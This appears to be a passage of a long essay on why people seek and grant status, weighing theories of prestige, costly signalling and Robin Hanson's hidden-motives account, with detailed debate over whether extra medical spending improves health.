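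Researchers disagree about how well dominance works among adults. Anderson and colleagues cite several studies in which it brought no influence, while Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, argue that evidence of its importance is accumulating. Cheng, in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, adds that relationships based on dominance are less stable. A blogger has to rely on prestige because readers can leave whenever they like. Someone who decides which projects get money may have both dominance and prestige, and may find it hard to tell whether people are friendly because they respect her or because she controls funding.

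### What the admirer gains

It is easy to see why someone would want the perks of prestige. The puzzle, as Simler says, is why other people provide them.

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), argue that people defer to skilled individuals in exchange for the chance to learn from them. Humans depend on skills they copy from one another, and someone who copies the best hunter will do better than someone who copies an average one. But copying him well requires watching him up close for a long time, and he has no reason to allow this unless he gets something in return. So his admirers flatter him and defer to him. Their deference also helps newcomers, who may not be able to judge hunting skill but can see whom others defer to.

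If this is right, prestigious people should tend to have real skill. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, found the evidence suggestive but hard to interpret. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, better hunters got more respect, but in another study men who knew more about medicinal plants were no more likely to be named as important. Hadza hunters in Tanzania with high reputations had better aim, stronger arms and more knowledge of animal calls, though not better eyesight. Some other studies measured only whether neighbours thought a person was skilled, so they can't show that admirers pick the right people to learn from.

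Simler has a different objection, which is that people often admire others for reasons unrelated to learning from them. He admires Meryl Streep but has no wish to act. Magnus Carlsen respects other chess grandmasters although he plays better than they do. People admire beauty, which nobody can learn, and they admire researchers more than teachers. The theory can explain some of this, because learners who follow the crowd will end up admiring anyone popular, but admiration for beauty is harder to explain this way.

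Simler prefers an idea he takes from Zahavi and from Jean-Louis Dessalles, a French cognitive scientist, that people admire those who would make good allies. Zahavi based his version on Arabian babblers, small desert birds that live in groups and appear to compete for the chance to help. For *Competition over guarding in the Arabian babbler*, Dattner, Zahavi and colleagues (2016) watched twelve groups for 637 hours. On 80% of days the top male stood guard more than any other bird. He often displaced the male below him, sometimes by bringing him food, and most often during courtship, when competition over breeding was fiercest. Several times a subordinate refused the food but immediately took a crumb from the observer, so it had not refused for lack of appetite. The paper concludes that guarding raises a bird's prestige and so its reproductive success.

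If so, other birds should treat guards better. *Are sentinels rewarded by their groupmates?* (2023) reports a test of this in twenty groups. Researchers fed birds until they stood guard, then recorded how groupmates treated them when they came down. The guards got no more mating or preening than usual and faced just as much aggression. Subordinates mated less than usual. A reputation for guarding might still bring rewards over months, which observations made just after a guard shift would miss. But for now, the evidence that babblers compete to guard is stronger than the evidence that they admire guards.

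Scott Alexander, in *Contra Simler on Prestige* (2015), complains that Simler has combined two theories about humans. The first is that admirers flatter a useful person to keep him in the group, but then each of them could leave the flattery to the rest. The second is that they flatter him to get favours for themselves, which makes it hard to explain why teenagers have posters of Justin Bieber, who will never do anything for them. Alexander suspects that prestige has several causes. He suggests, for example, that people admire publicly to tell others about themselves, so a fan of Elon Musk shows that he is keen on space and technology.

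Dessalles (2025), in *Why honor heroes?*, turns that thought into a model. Each person has a hidden quality, such as altruism, and shows it through acts that few others witness. Praising a hero gives her an opening to mention her own. Someone who speaks well of Greta Thunberg can go on to say that she shares lifts to work. Suppose there are N people, and each has a chance p₁ of noticing her good deeds if she keeps quiet and p₂ if she praises a hero. She can have at most k friends, each worth F to her, and praising costs c. She gains by praising if

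[min(p₂N, k) − min(p₁N, k)] × F > c.

Suppose there are 100 people, she can have at most five friends, and each friend is worth 10 to her. If praising the hero raises the chance that each person notices her deeds from 2% to 30%, her expected number of friends rises from two to five, so the praise is worthwhile as long as what she gives up for it is worth less than 30. If 5% of people would have noticed her deeds anyway, she gains nothing. The praise also adds to the hero's fame, which can make extreme acts of altruism worthwhile for a few people.

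In this model, people who have done nothing good keep quiet about heroes because attention would reveal that. This seems too strong, since plenty of people praise firefighters without having rescued anyone. The prediction follows from the assumption that listeners judge a speaker only by the deeds her praise reveals. But warm words alone surely win friends sometimes, so people can praise generosity without being generous.

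Hanson takes a more cynical view in *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance*, arguing that people often admire others because they have to. A conference organiser who leaves out the expected speakers will suffer for it, and a peer reviewer who relies too much on personal taste may not be invited again. Several organisations have told Hanson that they don't object to him but can't risk inviting him because of what others would say. On this view, prestige is also a form of power, enforced by the group's threats. This doesn't explain why people admire obscure musicians and dead mathematicians, whom nobody requires them to admire, but Hanson denies having claimed that prestige has only one function. In *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, he accepts that prestige was humanity's first big clue about whom to copy.

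The accounts can all be partly true. They still differ over when admiration should weaken.

| Account | What the admirer gains | When admiration should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Learning (Henrich and Gil-White) | Time with someone worth copying | The admirer has nothing to learn from the person |
| Alliance (Simler) | A capable friend | The person could never help the admirer |
| Display (Dessalles) | Friends among those who hear the praise | Nobody is listening |
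| Enforcement (Hanson) | Safety from the group's disapproval | The group cannot find out, or does not care |

A secret ballot for the best essay of the year would be a useful test of why members praise each other. If they vote for different people from those they praise in public, the wish to make friends or the fear of disapproval is shaping their praise. An observer could distinguish these motives by looking at how people praise. Someone afraid of disapproval has reason to say only what everybody else says, whereas someone looking for friends has reason to be more enthusiastic than others, even among strangers who could not punish her. Such tests show what sustains admiration now, but they are less informative about its origins, because an instinct that evolved in small bands, where any skilled person was a neighbour, may still operate when the skilled person is on television.

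### Competing to be generous

When people can choose their partners, they have reason to choose generous ones, so anyone who wants to be chosen has reason to be more generous than the competition. The biologist Gilbert Roberts called this competitive altruism in 1998. It gives people a practical reason to want a good reputation, since those known to be generous get better partners for trade, child-rearing or defence. Generosity is a believable signal for the same reason as the nestlings' begging, since someone who will stay in a partnership gains more from being chosen than a cheat does.

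Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested the idea in 2007 with a game played for money. Participants gave more when an observer could choose which of them to play with next than when they weren't competing to be chosen. Observers tended to choose the most generous participants. They were also more suspicious of generosity when the giver had most to gain by faking it, as one would expect if generosity serves as a signal.

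Gaining status can lead people to keep giving. Anderson and colleagues describe another experiment by Willer, in which participants played a round of games where they could contribute to a group fund. The experimenters then told some of them that the group thought them highly honourable and others that it thought them only moderately so. In the next round, those told they were highly honourable gave more than before, and the others gave less. Praise may therefore increase generosity, although faint praise reduced it in this experiment.

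However, *Be careful what you wish for* reports that people who seem to desire status receive less of it. Groups look for members who seem willing to help others, and someone who seeks admiration seems mainly interested in helping herself. People who want to be admired for generosity therefore have a reason to hide that wish, perhaps even from themselves.

### Display as courtship

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who has given a talk to effective altruists, thinks that many of these displays evolved to attract mates. In *The Mating Mind* (2000) he argued that art, humour, eloquence and kindness are human counterparts of the peacock's tail. A brain depends on so many genes that a witty or inventive person is unlikely to carry many harmful mutations. Kindness suggests that someone would be a good parent and partner. Because both sexes are choosy about long-term mates, both should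 have evolved to show off these qualities.

In David Buss's survey of 37 cultures in the 1980s, both men and women ranked kindness and intelligence near the top of what they wanted in a romantic partner. But people also want kind and intelligent friends, colleagues and neighbours, so the finding doesn't favour an explanation based on courtship over one based on choosing social partners in general. A more distinctive implication of Miller's account is that people should display these traits more when they have romance in mind.

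Vladas Griskevicius, Miller and colleagues reported just this in 2007. They put some participants in a romantic frame of mind, for example by showing them photographs of attractive people, and then asked what they would buy or whom they would help. Men became more willing to spend on showy luxuries but not on necessities, while women became more willing to help in public but not in private. Men became more helpful only when they could look heroic or dominant. The results fitted the theory well, and other researchers published similar ones about men's spending and risk-taking.

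The romantic priming experiments have not held up. David Shanks and colleagues (2015) analysed the published experiments and found strong signs that researchers had left failures unpublished or had tried different analyses until one worked. They also ran eight new studies with more than 1,600 participants, and none reproduced the effects. Their work concentrated on spending and risk, so the finding about women's public helping may still hold, but it came from the same kind of experiment and deserves the same caution. Romantic priming is therefore not good evidence that donors or essayists are trying to attract partners.

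Miller could still be right about the distant past. A taste for display might have evolved through courtship without growing stronger whenever someone sees an attractive face, and a happily married sixty-year-old might keep writing brilliant essays because he never lost that taste. But if Miller's theory is defended this way, it no longer makes the prediction that distinguished it from competitive altruism. It is then a plausible account of how the taste originated, but explains little about why a particular person is writing or giving today.

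### Whatever the local culture admires

Nobody's ancestors won respect by publishing forecasts or by giving money to a malaria charity. If the desire for status explains such behaviour, it must attach itself to standards that did not exist when it evolved. A LessWrong post, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argues that it does. The markers of status vary enormously between cultures, yet children reliably learn what counts as high status where they live, and some go on to plan careers over decades to achieve it. The post contrasts this with sex, which people learned to separate from reproduction as soon as they had contraceptives. (Its author was interested in what this might imply for giving AI systems lasting goals.)

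This explains how the same motive can lead one person to hunt, another to become a monk and another to blog. It also fits evidence that standards differ between groups. Anderson and colleagues mention a university research group in which status depended on technical skill and not on income. They also mention a study in which people in the United States sought status by stressing their competence, while Latin Americans stressed generosity. Standards can also change within a group. Tsimane villagers still respect good hunters, according to Jiménez and Mesoudi, but influence at village meetings now comes from schooling and fluent Spanish rather than hunting. A newcomer to a rationalist group could likewise learn within weeks that admitting an error earns more respect there than it did at her last job, and start admitting errors.

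Commenters on the post doubted that people have a single concept of status. A boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and also dream of being a film star, without anything in his mind connecting the two. One commenter suggested that he simply finds it rewarding to believe that others like him. The research on belonging counts against this if "like" means affection, because people seek respect even when it makes them less likeable. If "like" includes admiration, the disagreement is largely about how the brain produces the desire. Another commenter argued that people fit their cultures because schools, armies and companies invented ranks and ceremonies to exploit an existing desire.

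The most damaging objection concerns prediction. Suppose a man must choose between an evening with friends and an evening's work. If he sees his friends, he is improving his standing among them, and if he works, he is after a promotion. Someone replied that the idea still rules things out, since most of the things a person could do would gain him no status at all. That is true, but it is not much help with the choices people usually argue about, where each option would impress somebody. (Critics also complain that "status" itself has no agreed definition, which makes matters worse.)

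Alexander gives a good example, which he took from another blogger. At a medical conference of eminent professors, established doctors and new residents, only the women in the residents' group wore conspicuous jewellery, probably just because they had all come from a wedding where it was a gift. But status could have explained the jewellery in any of the three groups. Professors might have worn it to show their wealth, residents because they most needed to impress, and established doctors because residents could not afford it and professors did not need it.

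Anyone who wants to predict behaviour from status must first find out what the group admires, using evidence other than the behaviour being predicted, such as whose advice members follow and whom they invite to speak. If a group admires large donations, a status explanation predicts that members who want its respect will make sure others know how much they give. If it admires careful reasoning about where to give, the prediction is that they will publish their reasoning, perhaps without mentioning the amount. Their behaviour should also change soon after the group's taste does, even if their opinions about which charities do the most good stay the same.

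## How Hanson infers a hidden motive

Hanson usually starts with behaviour and works back to a motive, rather than predicting behaviour from what a group admires. He outlined this four-step method to 80,000 Hours in 2018, and *The Elephant in the Brain*, his book with Simler from the same year, applies it to ten areas of life.

1. State the purpose that people usually give for an activity, especially in public.
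2. Collect patterns of behaviour that this purpose predicts badly. Hanson calls these puzzles.
3. Propose another purpose that predicts them better.
4. Explain why people would not admit to it.

Students, for example, say they go to university to learn. Yet when Hanson worked in Silicon Valley, he sat in on Stanford classes without registering, and nobody minded. One professor wrote him a letter of recommendation. If students mainly wanted to learn, more people would attend Stanford classes for free. The last year of high school or college also raises pay three times as much as other years do, though students learn no more in it. Hanson adopts Caplan's alternative explanation that students mainly attend to show that they are clever, conscientious and willing to conform. That would explain both patterns, because an employer can see a degree but not what someone learned by sitting in on classes.

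Hanson accepts that students learn something. He compares the usual explanation, that students go to school to learn, to the excuse that the dog ate one's homework, which works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework. Likewise, when he says "X is not about Y", he still gives Y a smaller part in explaining X. He used politics as his example when he explained this formula on Overcoming Bias in 2008. High-school students eagerly elect class presidents with little idea what policies a president could influence, so he infers that they are voting on which faction gets more status, and he thinks national elections are similar.

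The method therefore has to show that one function matters more than another. A list of puzzles is weak evidence for that because it includes only behaviour that fits the usual purpose badly. The puzzles may all be real even if most behaviour fits that purpose well. Students who reread a difficult chapter or take questions to a tutor, for example, are doing what people who want to learn would do, but nobody puts them on a list of puzzles.

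### Why people would not know their own motives

Hanson uses social norms to explain why students would hide a wish to impress employers, even though it is hardly disgraceful. People expect one another to report and stop anyone who breaks a norm. Many norms concern motives. For example, people forgive a blow only if it was an accident. Everyone therefore benefits from having a respectable account of their own motives ready. Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions without making them.

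Simler and Hanson build on the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers's argument that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. In their account, people hide selfish motives more successfully when they are unaware of them, just as press secretaries can't let slip embarrassing facts they don't know.

This premise combines the claim that people's beliefs about themselves are biased in a flattering direction with the claim that this bias evolved because it helps them mislead others. Artir Kel, who reviewed the book on his blog Nintil, thinks there is plenty of evidence for the first claim and little for the second. He discusses a study the book cites, in which patients tried to remember their cholesterol test results months later. About 45% remembered a level lower than the true one, 24% remembered a higher one, and the rest got it right. The errors were more often favourable, but it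 is hard to see whom the patients were deceiving to their own advantage, and the researchers thought the patients simply wanted to feel better about themselves. Nearly 89% also remembered correctly whether their risk was low, medium or high, which is what they would need to know to act on it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "self-deception" means. Kel would reserve the term for someone who at some level still knows the truth and acts on it. Trivers and his co-author William von Hippel apply it to any bias in gathering, interpreting or remembering information that favours welcome conclusions. Kel grants that self-deception in this broad sense is everywhere. But the comparison with a press secretary needs the narrower sense, because it implies that another part of the mind makes decisions for reasons hidden from the rest.

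In *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, Hanson replied that the book leaves open how far people are lying and how far they are unaware of their motives, since this varies with the person and the occasion. He becomes suspicious when people overlook familiar purposes that are obviously connected to what they do. He told 80,000 Hours that students choose a subject knowing hardly anything about the jobs it leads to but a great deal about their dormitory and meal plan. They may be avoiding the information about jobs, but ordinary ignorance would look much the same, because a student can learn about a dormitory by walking round it, whereas finding out what history graduates earn takes some research.

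### Medicine as a way to show that you care

Hanson has worked out his method most fully for medicine. In *Showing That You Care* (published in *Medical Hypotheses* in 2008, about ten years after he wrote it), he collects observations that seem strange if people want medicine only for their health. People are keener to give friends and relatives medical help than other help, and they want others to see them giving it. They are more interested in public signs of a doctor's quality than in private information about it, and they support medical care paid for by the nation, the firm or the family. Extra spending on medicine also seems to do little for health compared with other influences.

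Hanson's explanation begins with small ancestral groups, in which people relied on allies to get through illness and injury but couldn't be sure who would remain an ally. Helping someone through a health crisis was good evidence of loyalty, so people evolved to give such help, to want others to notice it, and to feel reassured when they received it. Their descendants still treat medical care as a gift that shows concern. They care little about private information on whether the treatment works, much as someone choosing flowers for a hospital visit doesn't ask how long they will last.

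This satisfies most of the requirements of a signalling explanation. The carer is the sender, loyalty is the hidden quality, and the patient and their other allies are the audience. The carer gains by keeping allies. Hanson says that carers have to spend enough to distinguish themselves from "posers who didn't care as much". Presumably this deters fakers because someone who means to stay an ally for years gains more from the patient's recovery and gratitude than someone who is about to leave. Hanson also assumes that people "honestly cared" about those who remained their allies. So a daughter who insists on a second operation for her father may be acting only out of love, and the theory could still be right about why love takes that form.

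Referees for the journals that rejected the paper disputed the proposed function. One wrote that taxpayers are unlikely to place much weight on the care of an anonymous stranger. Another pointed out that national health insurance covers everybody, most of whom are not one's allies, and that employers may pay for care because they want reliable workers. A reader of Hanson's blog suggested that people may support care for strangers to show onlookers that they are caring in general, and admitted to a fear of seeming uncaring for opposing nationalised health care. This suggestion answers the objection about taxpayers, but it changes the theory, because the audience is now everyone who hears a person's opinions and the quality shown is kindness instead of loyalty to a particular patient.

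Simler and Hanson's book adds that only 8% of patients facing a dangerous operation would pay more than $50 to learn the death rates of different surgeons and hospitals, which varied a good deal. When the American government published hospitals' death rates, admissions barely changed, but they fell after a prominent news story about a single death. Simler and Hanson infer that patients are more concerned with the public reputation of their care than with its quality.

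Kel checked the research and found that only 12% of patients had known before their operation that such data existed. Once they knew, 56% were interested in seeing it. Much of the apparent indifference was therefore ignorance. The 8% figure is still puzzling if patients care only about surviving, since $50 is little compared with the risk of death. But it doesn't favour Hanson's explanation over others. Patients may distrust official statistics, or prefer the word of a friend who has had the operation, as the study suggested.

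Hanson made a more useful prediction in a conversation with his colleague, the economist Tyler Cowen. He said that people push one another to get medicine without caring much whether it works, because neither the patient nor the onlookers know if it does. If the audience were better informed, givers would take more care over what they gave. Researchers could test this by showing hospital death rates to some patients' relatives and, in private, to other patients. If medicine is largely a gift, the patients whose relatives saw the figures should switch hospitals more often than those who saw them privately.

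### Does extra medicine improve health?

The most disputed puzzle is whether extra medicine does any good. Hanson relies mainly on the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s. Researchers randomly assigned about 7,700 Americans to one of five kinds of insurance for three to five years. The most generous plan made all care free, while the least generous covered almost nothing until a family had spent $1,000. People with better insurance used 30 to 40% more medicine but, in Hanson's summary, were no healthier.

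The psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticised this argument in 2024. The paper he read reported ten outcomes. Better insurance made no difference to the five that came from questionnaires, nor to smoking, weight or cholesterol. Alexander finds the last three results unsurprising, since doctors in the 1970s could offer little beyond advice for them. Vision improved because insurance paid for glasses. Blood pressure also improved, by an amount that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time.

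Hanson dismisses the improvement in blood pressure because the researchers measured up to thirty outcomes. This objection is reasonable, because if a treatment did nothing and the thirty measures were independent, at least one would look this good about 60% of the time (1 − 0.97³⁰). But a follow-up study found that the effect was three times larger in people with high blood pressure than in others, and that better insurance made people with high blood pressure 20 percentage points more likely to get treatment for it. A chance improvement would be unlikely to be concentrated in the patients doctors were treating. The RAND researchers estimated that free care would prevent about 11 deaths within five years among every 1,000 high-risk men aged fifty, though they did not think this enough to justify free care for all adults.

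Alexander's main objection applies to all such experiments. Insurance can improve someone's blood pressure only if it leads to more visits to the doctor, the visits lead to more diagnoses, the diagnoses lead to more treatment, and the treatment works. An experiment can lose the effect at any of these steps. He compares such experiments to testing whether guns kill by handing out vouchers for guns and counting murders.

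An experiment in Oregon shows how much this matters. In 2008 the state held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans. After two years the winners reported better health and less depression, though much of the improvement in self-reported health came before they had used the insurance. Their blood sugar was no lower than that of the losers. About 17.5% of winners were taking diabetes drugs, compared with 12.5% of losers. Clinical trials find that the drugs lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about one percentage point. If 5% more people take them, the average for the whole group should fall by

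0.05 × 1 = 0.05 percentage points.

The experiment's margin of error was 0.1 either way, so it could not have detected the drugs working exactly as doctors say they do.

Hanson and Alexander also disagreed about an experiment in Karnataka, India, where researchers gave about half of 52,300 people free or cheaper access to hospital insurance. Alexander says the insurance hardly changed how much care people got. In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson quotes the researchers' finding that after eighteen months, 13.5% of those with free insurance were using it each year, against 7.7% of the comparison group. Alexander replied that this increase was clear only when the researchers counted the effect of people's neighbours also having insurance. Hanson sees no reason that should matter, and he is right that use rose. But the study could not rule out an average improvement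 in health of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The group's average would rise by only that much if ten extra people in a hundred got hospital care and each improved by a full standard deviation, which would be a large improvement.

These criticisms concern the second step of Hanson's method. If the experiments were too weak to detect ordinary medical benefits, their failure to find any is not a puzzle, and explaining why people want more care does not require a hidden motive.

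### What Hanson means by marginal medicine

Hanson protested that he had never called all medicine useless. *The Elephant in the Brain* says that vaccines, emergency medicine and obstetrics save many lives. It asks whether $7,000 of medicine a year makes people healthier than $5,000 does. He pointed out that in 2007 he had proposed cutting medicine in half, and that he would have proposed cutting all of it if he thought it worthless. The health economist Dana Goldman, replying to that proposal in Cato Unbound's *Half Right* (2007), had agreed that better nutrition, sanitation and reduced smoking explain much of the gain in life expectancy that people credit to doctors.

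Hanson can accept that some treatments work very well and still doubt that the average extra treatment does. This weakens one of Alexander's arguments. He showed that patients now survive many diseases better than they used to. Deaths within a month of a heart attack, for example, fell from 20% in 1995 to 12.4% in 2015, even though the patients were slightly older.

But Hanson had also written that doctors cannot tell useful treatments from the rest, and had cast doubt on how many lives antibiotics saved. In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander therefore asked him to choose between three positions. If nobody can tell good treatments from bad and the average treatment is worth having, people should keep all of them. If nobody can tell and the average treatment is not worth having, people should be as sceptical of antibiotics as of any other treatment. If people can tell, they should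 drop the bad treatments, which most doctors already believe.

In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson chose the last option and added that mainstream medicine doesn't identify nearly enough waste to cut spending in half. He suggested that patients ask how strongly their doctor recommends a treatment, whether small hospitals and low-spending regions offer it, how it fares in systematic reviews, and whether they would pay for it themselves. In *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Alexander apologised for doubting him and called Hanson's position reasonable and not far from his own, though he still disagreed about the insurance studies.

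A study that Alexander quotes in the same post raises doubts about the last of Hanson's questions. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, in effect gives 65-year-olds a drug budget that depends on their month of birth. Once they exceed it, they pay much more for their drugs. A budget $100 a month smaller raised their monthly death rate by about 14%. The patients at greatest risk, such as those most likely to have a heart attack, cut back most on the drugs that would have helped them. In his 2007 essay Hanson had said that medicine people would not buy with their own money is "as likely to hurt as to help", but more of these patients died when they gave up drugs rather than pay for them.

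### Newer evidence on insurance and deaths

Alexander also relied on an accidental experiment by the American tax authority. In 2017 it meant to write to the 4.5 million households it had fined for lacking health insurance, urging them to buy it, but its budget ran out and it left out 600,000 at random. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death over two years for every 1,648 who got the letter. Hanson objected that the result was much weaker for the other age ranges the researchers tried. He also found it implausibly large, since a 10% fall in deaths for each month of insurance would compound to a thirteenfold fall over two years.

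Jacob Goldin, one of the researchers, replied in an email that Alexander published. He said they chose the age range because younger people rarely die and fewer of them bought insurance after getting the letter. He also said the first months of insurance may do more good than later ones, so multiplying the effect over two years makes no sense. The two groups had died at the same rate before the letters went out, he added, and their death rates moved further apart afterwards. Goldin regards the study as strong evidence that insurance saves lives but weak evidence of how many, which seems fair.

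In 2025, a much larger study, Wyse and Meyer's *Saved by Medicaid*, linked census and tax records for 37 million low-income adults and compared states that expanded Medicaid at different times or not at all. Expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and, according to UChicago News' *New research shows Medicaid expansion reduced mortality*, reduced deaths among low-income adults by 2.5%. If all of that benefit went to the new enrollees, their death rate fell by about 21% (2.5 ÷ 12). In total, expansion saved about 27,400 lives between 2010 and 2022.

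States were not chosen by lottery to expand Medicaid, so other differences between states could have contributed to the fall in deaths. A chart in NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* shows a change in the death rate of about −2% even before expansion, −2.5% in the first year after it and close to −6% by the seventh. The growing difference is therefore better evidence than the early one. But the study addresses two complaints from the earlier dispute. It is large enough to detect changes in deaths directly, and Wyse and Meyer committed to their analysis plan in advance. Hanson had distrusted studies of this kind because researchers can try different analyses until they find a benefit. Tradeoffs' *New Studies Show How Cutting Medicaid Could Be Deadly* (2025) reported the study alongside another in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that also found that Medicaid saves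 lives.

The claim that extra medicine has little effect on health now looks wrong for poor people who had no insurance, though it may still be right for people who already have good insurance. Hanson could correctly say that Wyse and Meyer's result doesn't show whether well-insured people would be just as healthy with less medicine. But the Oregon experiment also compared poor people with and without Medicaid, so he can't count it in his favour while setting aside Wyse and Meyer.

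None of this refutes the idea that medicine shows concern. A son who pays for his mother's heart surgery may both save her life and show that he loves her. But it does remove part of Hanson's reason for thinking that health can't be the main purpose. Some of that reason remains, because even Alexander believes that a lot of medicine is useless. Doctors order too many tests and give antibiotics for viruses to please patients, and Britain spends about half as much per person as the United States with similar results.

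### Other explanations for the same facts

Kel accepts most of what Simler and Hanson report, including that much medicine is waste. "It is the interpretation I take issue with," he writes. He thinks doctors and patients want good health but often don't know what works. Patients who pay little for treatment reasonably choose the expensive one in case it is better. Doctors lobby for rules that keep nurses from competing with them. He treats the puzzles about education the same way, arguing that most students don't know they could walk into a lecture at Stanford and that many would feel like freeloaders if they did.

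Hanson answered that anyone can find a separate explanation for each puzzle. Ignorance alone would lead people to consume too little medicine as often as too much, so Kel has to assume that they err in one direction and that they do so in many countries and centuries. The probability of the whole account is the product of the probabilities of its assumptions, so each added assumption lowers it. An account that explains many puzzles with a single purpose needs fewer assumptions.

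The principle is sound, but it doesn't clearly favour Hanson. *Showing That You Care* makes about seven assumptions about ancestral life, including that people with fewer allies suffered more crises of other kinds. If each were independent and 90% likely, the chance that all seven were true would be 48%. In *Ad hoc explanations*, Kel also argues that his own assumptions are close to certain, because almost everyone agrees that people care about their health and that the human body is hard to understand.

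Kel also has evidence about the direction of the error. Surveys find that both doctors and patients tend to overestimate the benefits of treatment and underestimate its harms. American doctors say that about a fifth of care is unnecessary, and that they recommend it because they fear lawsuits and because patients press for it. Patients usually recover from minor illnesses anyway, which makes useless remedies appear to work. Hanson replied that a general bias can't explain why people consume too much medicine in particular, since they can't consume too much of everything. But illnesses clear up on their own far more often than, say, plumbing problems, so Kel does have a reason specific to medicine.

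One of Kel's objections is weaker. He says that if medicine is a way to show concern, people should give one another blood tests for their birthdays, but Hanson's theory is about help in a crisis.

Hanson and Kel tried to settle the matter with a bet. Kel expected waste to disappear as medical knowledge improved, and health spending to fall as a share of national income. Hanson offered $10,000 at even odds that the share would rise over ten years in the richest quarter of countries. Kel wanted the bet to run for forty. Over either period, the result would have been weak evidence, because ageing populations and expensive new treatments that work could raise spending whichever of them was right. A better test would be whether doctors and patients give up a particular treatment after learning that it is useless. Kel's account predicts that they will, while Hanson's implies that they should be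 slower to do so, at least as long as friends and relatives still think well of it.

Even if signalling does explain useless treatment, Hanson may have the wrong sender. In *Aversive medical treatments signal a need for support*, de Barra, Cownden and Jansson model mathematically why people have so often used treatments that are unpleasant and do no good. Sick people depend on others to look after them, and healthy people can exploit this by pretending to be ill. Submitting to a horrible treatment helps to show that one's illness is real. In this model, the patient signals need to the carers. King Charles, who could command as much care as he wanted, fits Hanson's version better. The persistence of useless medicine doesn't show which account is right, because both predict it.

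Hanson concedes that the book doesn't prove hidden motives are central, and says it was meant to make the idea plausible to a wide audience. Kel said he had taken its claims to be firmer. A reader who hears that "medicine isn't about health" could easily make the same mistake.

### Real feelings and distal causes

Hanson answers people who say they are only following their feelings with his point about hunger and nutrition. He calls his explanations distal, meaning further back in the chain of causes. In an early exchange, Yudkowsky took him to be saying that nobody really wants to be honest in business. Hanson replied that they were probably talking about different levels of causation.

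The reply works, but it makes the fourth step of his method harder to justify. People don't know why evolution gave them a taste for sugar, and nobody suspects them of hiding the reason from themselves. If the hidden motive is also only a distal cause, we would expect people not to know about it, and we don't need a press secretary to explain their ignorance. Self-deception becomes relevant only if people also have the motive in the ordinary sense, as when a man wants his relatives to see how much he is spending on his mother's care. Evidence about how the wish to care evolved can't establish that people have such a motive.

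The philosopher Agnes Callard pressed Hanson on this in *Hidden Motives*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. She said that she learned nothing about her sexual desires from being told they evolved to produce children, because what she wanted felt so different. Hanson replied that the evolutionary account explains details, such as whom people find attractive. He added that people tend to present their immediate reasons as if these were all anyone needed to know, and that pointing to more distant causes corrects this. He doubted that his book had changed most readers' behaviour much.

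Hanson said that thinking about hidden motives had helped him with medicine. When he feels ill, he tells himself not to worry about whether he sees a doctor today or tomorrow, because the doctor probably won't make much difference and he mostly needs to feel that someone cares. But this advice depends on the medicine being ineffective, not on why people want it. A man with chest pains should go to hospital at once, even if humans evolved to seek treatment for reassurance.

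### "Well over 90 percent"

In the 2018 *Conversations with Tyler* episode "Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception", Tyler Cowen asked Hanson for a rough estimate of how much human behaviour can ultimately be traced to signalling. Hanson answered, "In a rich society like ours, well over 90 percent." When asked for an exception, he gave scratching one's backside as an example of voluntary behaviour that has little to do with signalling.

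He did not say what the 90% was a percentage of. It can hardly be hours, because people spend about a third of their lives asleep. It might be the share of acts that tell an observer something about the person, in which case 90% is probably too low, but nobody would dispute the claim. Or it might be the share of behaviour that would change if people no longer gained from what others learned about them. These two shares can differ widely. All of the giving by Askell's imaginary donor conveys something about her, but only a fifth of it depends on the personal benefit.

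Later in the conversation Hanson made a different claim that is easier to believe, that almost everything people do "has a big signaling part". If signalling supplied 30% of the motivation for 95 out of every 100 acts and none for the rest, it would play a big part in 95% of behaviour but supply less than 29% of the motivation overall. If the usual purpose supplied the other 70% of the motivation for those 95 acts, none of them would be "about" signalling in Hanson's sense.

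Cowen also objected that nobody evolved to visit the Minneapolis Institute of Art at age 74, so such visits may be an accidental result of very general human traits. Hanson replied that people respond to cues that mattered to their ancestors, such as whether something is difficult or expensive, and that art provides these cues. Hanson may be right about where the taste for art came from, but if a taste for impressive objects once helped people win allies, every museum visit can "ultimately" be traced to signalling, even one that the visitor never mentions to anyone.

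Hanson offered no count to support a figure like 90%. To produce one, a researcher would have to sample ordinary activities, including cooking dinner alone and looking for lost keys as well as choosing a university, before looking for puzzles in any of them. The researcher would then have to estimate how much time or money people would still spend on each activity if it could no longer affect what others thought of them.

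## Testing the explanation against its rivals

A man who wears an expensive watch may be signalling that he is rich, and a rich man who wears a cheap one may be countersignalling. If status can explain both choices, neither can be evidence against it. Members of LessWrong have raised this objection since at least 2011, and *The Futility of Status and Signalling* (2022), by a member who writes as Ape in the coat, argues it at length. The post, prompted by a dispute over how effective altruists should respond to fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, compares status to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. When a flame went out in a closed jar, chemists could say that the air had become saturated with phlogiston. Ape in the coat argues that both ideas can explain whatever has happened but can't predict anything.

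Countersignalling works only on an audience that has other evidence of the quality, so it can't explain every missing signal. A rich man who wears a cheap watch as a countersignal would be expected to wear a better one where nobody knows him. If he wears the cheap one everywhere, he probably doesn't care about watches.

A commenter called Razied replied to the post, predicting that people who seek status should be annoyed when a manager mentions their idea in a meeting without crediting them, and should sometimes bring up their own achievements. Razied added that anyone who doesn't mind going uncredited is almost certainly not seeking status. That goes too far, because groups tend to give less status to people who seem to want it, so someone who wants it badly may learn to hide their annoyance. But they should still show it somewhere, perhaps in what they tell their family that evening.

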